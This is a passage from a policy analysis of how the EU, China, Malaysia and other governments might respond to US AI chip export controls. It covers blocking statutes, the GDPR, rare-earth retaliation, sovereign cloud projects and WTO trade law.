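The AI Diffusion Rule gave 18 allies unlimited access to chips. Ten of them were members of the European Union, and the EU's other 17 members faced limits. This divided a single market in which companies in Warsaw and Berlin are supposed to compete on equal terms. In January 2025 two senior members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the rule in a joint statement, quoted in TRT World's *EU criticises US restrictions on AI chip exports*. They argued that selling chips to the whole EU without restrictions was in America's economic and security interest.

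The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, so the limits never took effect. It is hard to give the EU much credit for this, because Nvidia and other American companies had also fought the rule. That August, in a joint trade statement with the United States, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips in return for access. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* warns that unless the EU's members are more united, its AI policy will continue to follow from commitments like these, which it makes to avoid tariffs and controls.

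The Commission does not seem to have objected publicly to the November 2026 rule, which leaves most European companies free to buy chips. Its complaints that month were about other US plans. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that several member states had concerns about Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI supply chains, including the risk to their freedom to regulate. On 30 November Šefčovič criticized the MATCH Act, a US bill that would force the Dutch company ASML to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. He said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. A European government could make the same objection to the remote access rule if a large European cloud company lost its chip supply because of a Chinese customer.

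Israel may now have more reason to bargain. Holland & Knight notes that a separate part of the November rule keeps Israeli chip designers from qualifying as "authorized", which affects whether factories can ship their most advanced chips without a license.

### Laws that forbid compliance

A blocking statute bars companies from complying with certain foreign laws, so a data center operator that obeys US rules may break the law in a country that has one.

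China's Commerce Ministry issued blocking rules on 9 January 2021. They cover foreign measures that unjustifiably stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with companies in a third country. A Chinese company affected by such a measure must report it within 30 days. The ministry and other agencies then decide whether the measure is unjustified, and the ministry can order people not to comply with it. Anyone who complies despite an order risks a lawsuit from the Chinese company harmed as a result, though a company can apply for permission to comply.

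The 2021 rules fit section 744.24 unusually well because the section interferes in contracts between Chinese developers and, for example, Malaysian data centers. In November 2026 the ministry complained that the United States was interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, according to the Brazilian newspaper Jornal do Comércio. That complaint is close to the test in the rules. But the ministry has been cautious about using them and published no order against a foreign measure in their first four years.

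China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, adopted on 10 June 2021, forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory restrictions on Chinese citizens and organizations. The ban applies without a government order. A Chinese company harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court. The government can also freeze the assets of people involved in making or carrying out the restrictions, bar them from China and ban dealings with them. Regulations issued in March 2025 let officials summon a company that is helping to carry out foreign restrictions and order it to stop.

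On 21 May 2025, China's commerce ministry responded to new BIS guidance, which warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls, reasoning that Huawei probably made them with US technology. The ministry said that anyone who implemented the US measures or helped to do so could be breaking Chinese law, as SHINE's *China calls US attempt to ban Chinese chips 'unilateral bullying and protectionism'* reported. BIS had by then softened its announcement, which originally said that using the chips anywhere in the world violated US rules. The guidance itself stayed in place, and China does not appear to have publicly punished any company for following it.

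If a Malaysian operator cuts off a developer in Shanghai because of the 2026 rule, the developer could sue there and might well win, but it would struggle to collect if the operator has no property in China. Chinese law has much more force against a company that does business in both countries, such as an American server maker with Chinese factories and customers. Such a company can ask BIS for a license or ask the Chinese ministry for permission to comply with US law. If both refuse, it has to decide which market matters more.

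The EU's 1996 blocking statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, bars European courts from enforcing judgments based on those laws, and lets companies sue for losses the laws cause them. It does not cover US chip controls because they are not in the annex, which deals with American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could add them unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. But that would forbid companies to follow the kind of technology controls that the EU told Washington in 2025 it planned to adopt.

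A case about a telephone contract shows how hard the statute is to apply. In 2018, after the United States restored sanctions on Iran, Telekom Deutschland, whose parent group does about half of its business in the United States, ended its contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company can normally end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests that it was obeying an American law listed in the statute, it must prove that it wasn't. The court also told national judges to consider how much the company would lose by keeping the customer. A company that drops a customer without explanation therefore has a fair chance of avoiding liability, even where the statute applies.

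### A German reseller and its customers' identities

European data protection law can unintentionally obstruct US rules. Suppose the 2024 cloud customer proposal were in force, and an American provider asked a German reseller of its cloud service for the identity files of all the reseller's foreign customers, so that it could pass them to the US government. Those files would include the names and addresses of the customers' owners.

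The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It covers the names and addresses of a corporate customer's owners, but generally not the company's own name and registration number. The reseller therefore needs a lawful basis for disclosing the owners' data and a lawful way to send it outside the EU.

The main obstacle is finding a lawful basis for processing owners' names, since an American regulation doesn't count as a legal duty under EU law. Consent has to be freely given, and people can withdraw it. If a customer can't get service without agreeing, the consent is doubtful, and a shareholder in another country may never have been asked. The contract is also a weak basis, because most of the owners are not parties to it and the service would work just as well without their names.

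That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the reseller to show that it has a lawful interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the effect on the people concerned doesn't outweigh it. Checking customers' identities to prevent fraud should meet this test, but sending every file to a foreign government probably would not. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that helping law enforcement is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a private company whose business is commercial. The reseller could reply that its real interest is the commercial one of keeping its supplier, but it would still have to explain why the supplier needs the files of thousands of customers who aren't suspected of anything.

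Sending the data to the United States is easier. In 2023 the Commission decided that American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect personal data adequately, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. If the provider has joined, the reseller can send it data that the reseller has a lawful basis for disclosing. The framework also takes into account that American companies have to obey US law.

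If the Commerce Department ordered the reseller directly to hand over the files, the order would have no force of its own in the EU under Article 48 of the GDPR unless it was based on an international agreement. The 2024 proposal would rely on the provider's contract instead, so Article 48 might not apply, though a European regulator could still see the contract as a way around it.

| What the American provider asks for | Likely result under the GDPR |
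|---|---|
| A description of how the reseller checks its customers | Lawful, since it contains no customer data |
| A statement that a corporate customer has no owner in an arms-embargoed country | Usually lawful, if it identifies no individual |
| The file on one customer, with specific reasons for suspicion | Uncertain, and safer through a treaty on legal assistance |
| The files on all foreign customers | Probably unlawful |

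The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but a reseller whose checks are inadequate could lose its American supplier. The reseller's best option is to check its customers thoroughly, keep the files in Germany and pass on only its conclusions. The 2024 proposal mostly allows this, because it doesn't require resellers to submit every file. The conflict becomes serious when US investigators want a customer's name quickly.

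A German reseller could also arguably break Germany's foreign trade rules by promising in writing not to serve companies based in China. The rules forbid residents to declare that they are joining a boycott of another country, unless the United Nations, the EU or Germany has imposed sanctions too.

The 2026 remote access rule already raises a smaller version of the same problem, because a German data center has to answer its chip supplier's questions about who owns its customers. For most customers it can answer without naming anyone, but if one person in Hangzhou owns the customer, the answer may be personal data.

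### Retaliation

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS released the rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (The Straits Times, *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to China's state-run Global Times. Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be.

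After BIS issued the Affiliates Rule in September 2025, China announced new controls on 9 October on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets, electronics and weapons. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese license to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value, or if the rare earth materials in them were made with Chinese technology. China would have decided case by case whether to grant licenses for some advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

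China's new controls in effect copied the two American rules it complains about most, the one on US components in foreign products and the foreign direct product rule. This makes its objection to long-arm jurisdiction less convincing, but the threat of the controls worked, and within weeks the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended the controls.

The November 2026 rule has not led to a similar exchange. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days after the ministry's threat and discussed AI, among other things. By 5 December BIS had not amended the rule, and China does not appear to have announced countermeasures against it. The truce that lowered tariffs in 2025 is due to expire in January 2027, which gives China a reason to wait. It can raise the rule in talks about extending the truce, and BIS can offer licenses without repealing the rule.

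China's ability to retaliate by restricting rare earths is also limited in practice, because each cutoff gives its customers more reason to pay for mines and magnet factories elsewhere. The threat is therefore most useful if China doesn't carry it out for long.

### Computing power at home

A government can avoid much of this by having computing power that the United States can't cut off. That depends on what it builds.

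European "sovereign cloud" policy began mainly as a response to American demands for data. France's SecNumCloud certificate is one of the strictest versions. To protect customers from non-European law, it limits non-European companies to owning 24 percent of a provider individually and 39 percent together. In December 2025 S3NS, a company controlled by the French defense group Thales, obtained the certificate for a cloud that runs on Google's technology. Two months earlier, the European Commission had opened a tender worth up to €180 million for sovereign cloud services for EU institutions.

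The argument for such projects became stronger in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models for foreign nationals, including those from allied countries. The Commission called this another illustration of why Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to Mediafax's *SUA limitează accesul străinilor la AI avansată*. In *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (2026), a German news agency report, Virkkunen said nobody should hold a "kill switch" for Europe's critical infrastructure. The Commission had recently presented a package of measures on technological sovereignty, which she distinguished from protectionism.

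A European-owned cloud in France removes two of America's usual grounds for jurisdiction, the location of the server and the nationality of the provider. But if its chips come from Nvidia, section 744.24 applies to it as much as to a Malaysian colocation site, and BIS can refuse to license the next shipment. Europe has no chipmaker that rivals Nvidia in AI accelerators, so its sovereign clouds can protect customers' data from American demands much better than they can protect their own supply of chips.

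China is trying to replace American chips with its own, but it can't yet make enough for its own developers, let alone for export. For now, other governments that buy Huawei chips to depend less on the United States may find American ones harder to get. On 19 May 2025, less than a week after BIS issued its guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project using them, with 3,000 due by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry said that the project was a private one. Huawei's presence in Brazil later counted against that country too.

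### A complaint to the World Trade Organization

Malaysia or China could also argue that the 2026 rule breaks world trade law. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) restricts government measures that affect trade in services, and renting out computing power is a service. If a Malaysian operator rents chips to a customer in Singapore, that is trade between two members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), even though the US imposed the measure affecting it.

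Under the WTO's most-favored-nation rule, a country must treat service suppliers from one member no worse than similar suppliers from any other. Malaysia could point out that a Malaysian data center needs a US license for new chips, while a Norwegian one serving the same kind of customer does not. The United States would answer that it is regulating chips, which are goods. That might not be enough, because WTO judges have accepted since a 1997 dispute over bananas that one measure can affect both goods and services. Malaysia would have to base its case on computing its data centers sell abroad, since renting computing to a bank in Kuala Lumpur isn't international trade.

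China's position is weaker because the US rule discriminates against Chinese customers, while the most-favored-nation rule protects suppliers. China would have a stronger case if it focused on companies like Alibaba, which sells cloud services as well as renting computing power abroad.

The most obvious discrimination is the exemption for American companies in the five high-risk countries. ABES complained about it in Brazil, and a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times took it as evidence that the United States was also pursuing its commercial interests. GATS requires equal treatment of foreign and domestic suppliers only in sectors where a country has promised it. The US promises cover foreign companies that serve the US market, so the agreement probably doesn't help a Brazilian cloud company with Brazilian customers.

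A complaint about goods would be simpler, because the WTO's main agreement on goods prohibits most export restrictions, including licenses. China filed such a complaint against the original chip controls in December 2022, but it does not appear to have produced a ruling.

Even a good complaint would have to overcome the security exception in Article XIV *bis* of GATS. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action relates to services that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, relates to nuclear materials, or is taken during war or another "emergency in international relations". The agreement on goods has a very similar exception.

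The United States says that each country decides for itself whether the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine, a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed and whether the country had invoked security in good faith. The panel still ruled for Russia, given the state of its relations with Ukraine. In 2022, panels rejected the US argument that security justified its tariffs on steel and aluminum, because the tensions the United States described were not serious enough to be an emergency.

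The chip rule is easier to defend than steel tariffs because advanced AI has military uses. But most rentals to ByteDance or Alibaba don't supply the Chinese army, so the United States would have trouble relying on the military exception. It would probably have to argue that its rivalry with China is an emergency, which is harder when the two governments hold regular summits and negotiate trade truces.

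A WTO ruling against the United States would have little practical effect. The Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked appointments. A country that loses before a panel can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did in the steel cases.

### What each response costs

| Response | Main cost to the government | Who else pays |
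|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Less control over its own data centers, and friction with China | Operators that lose Chinese customers |
| Bargaining | Investment pledges and dependence on American suppliers | Companies that have to cut ties with China |
| Legal obstruction | Little at first, but companies may avoid the country | Companies caught between two laws |
| Retaliation | Lost exports, and a risk of more US restrictions | Exporters, and foreign manufacturers that need the goods |
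| Own capacity | Large subsidies for many years | Users of slower or more expensive services |

Cooperating with the US would cost Malaysia less than the alternatives. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the US restrictions could take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027 in the worst case, with data centers disrupted for six months and a quarter of ongoing construction postponed. The economy grew 5.5 percent in the third quarter of 2026, so the country could absorb the loss. If Malaysia refused to cooperate, it would still bear much of this cost, because operators would still need American chips. It would also risk import restrictions and a lower standing under US export rules.

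The political downside for Malaysia is harder to measure. Its government is helping to enforce a rule that favors American companies over Malaysian ones. Malaysian operators may accept that if BIS grants licenses quickly, but if licenses take many months, the government will have trouble explaining what it gained by cooperating.

Bargaining suits countries with money to invest, though even the UAE got an approval for its main AI companies that expires after nine months. Singapore has less money to invest but can offer reliable enforcement. Indonesia and Thailand would first have to build export control systems, which they may want anyway if they hope to keep attracting data centers.

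Legal obstruction and retaliation make sense mainly for China. A blocking law has little force unless companies need access to the country's market, and threats work only if the country sells something others can't do without. The EU has the market but has so far preferred to negotiate. China has both the market and the essential exports, but it has a reason to hold back, because punishing Malaysian data centers for obeying the United States would hurt one of the countries where its own developers most want to rent computing power.
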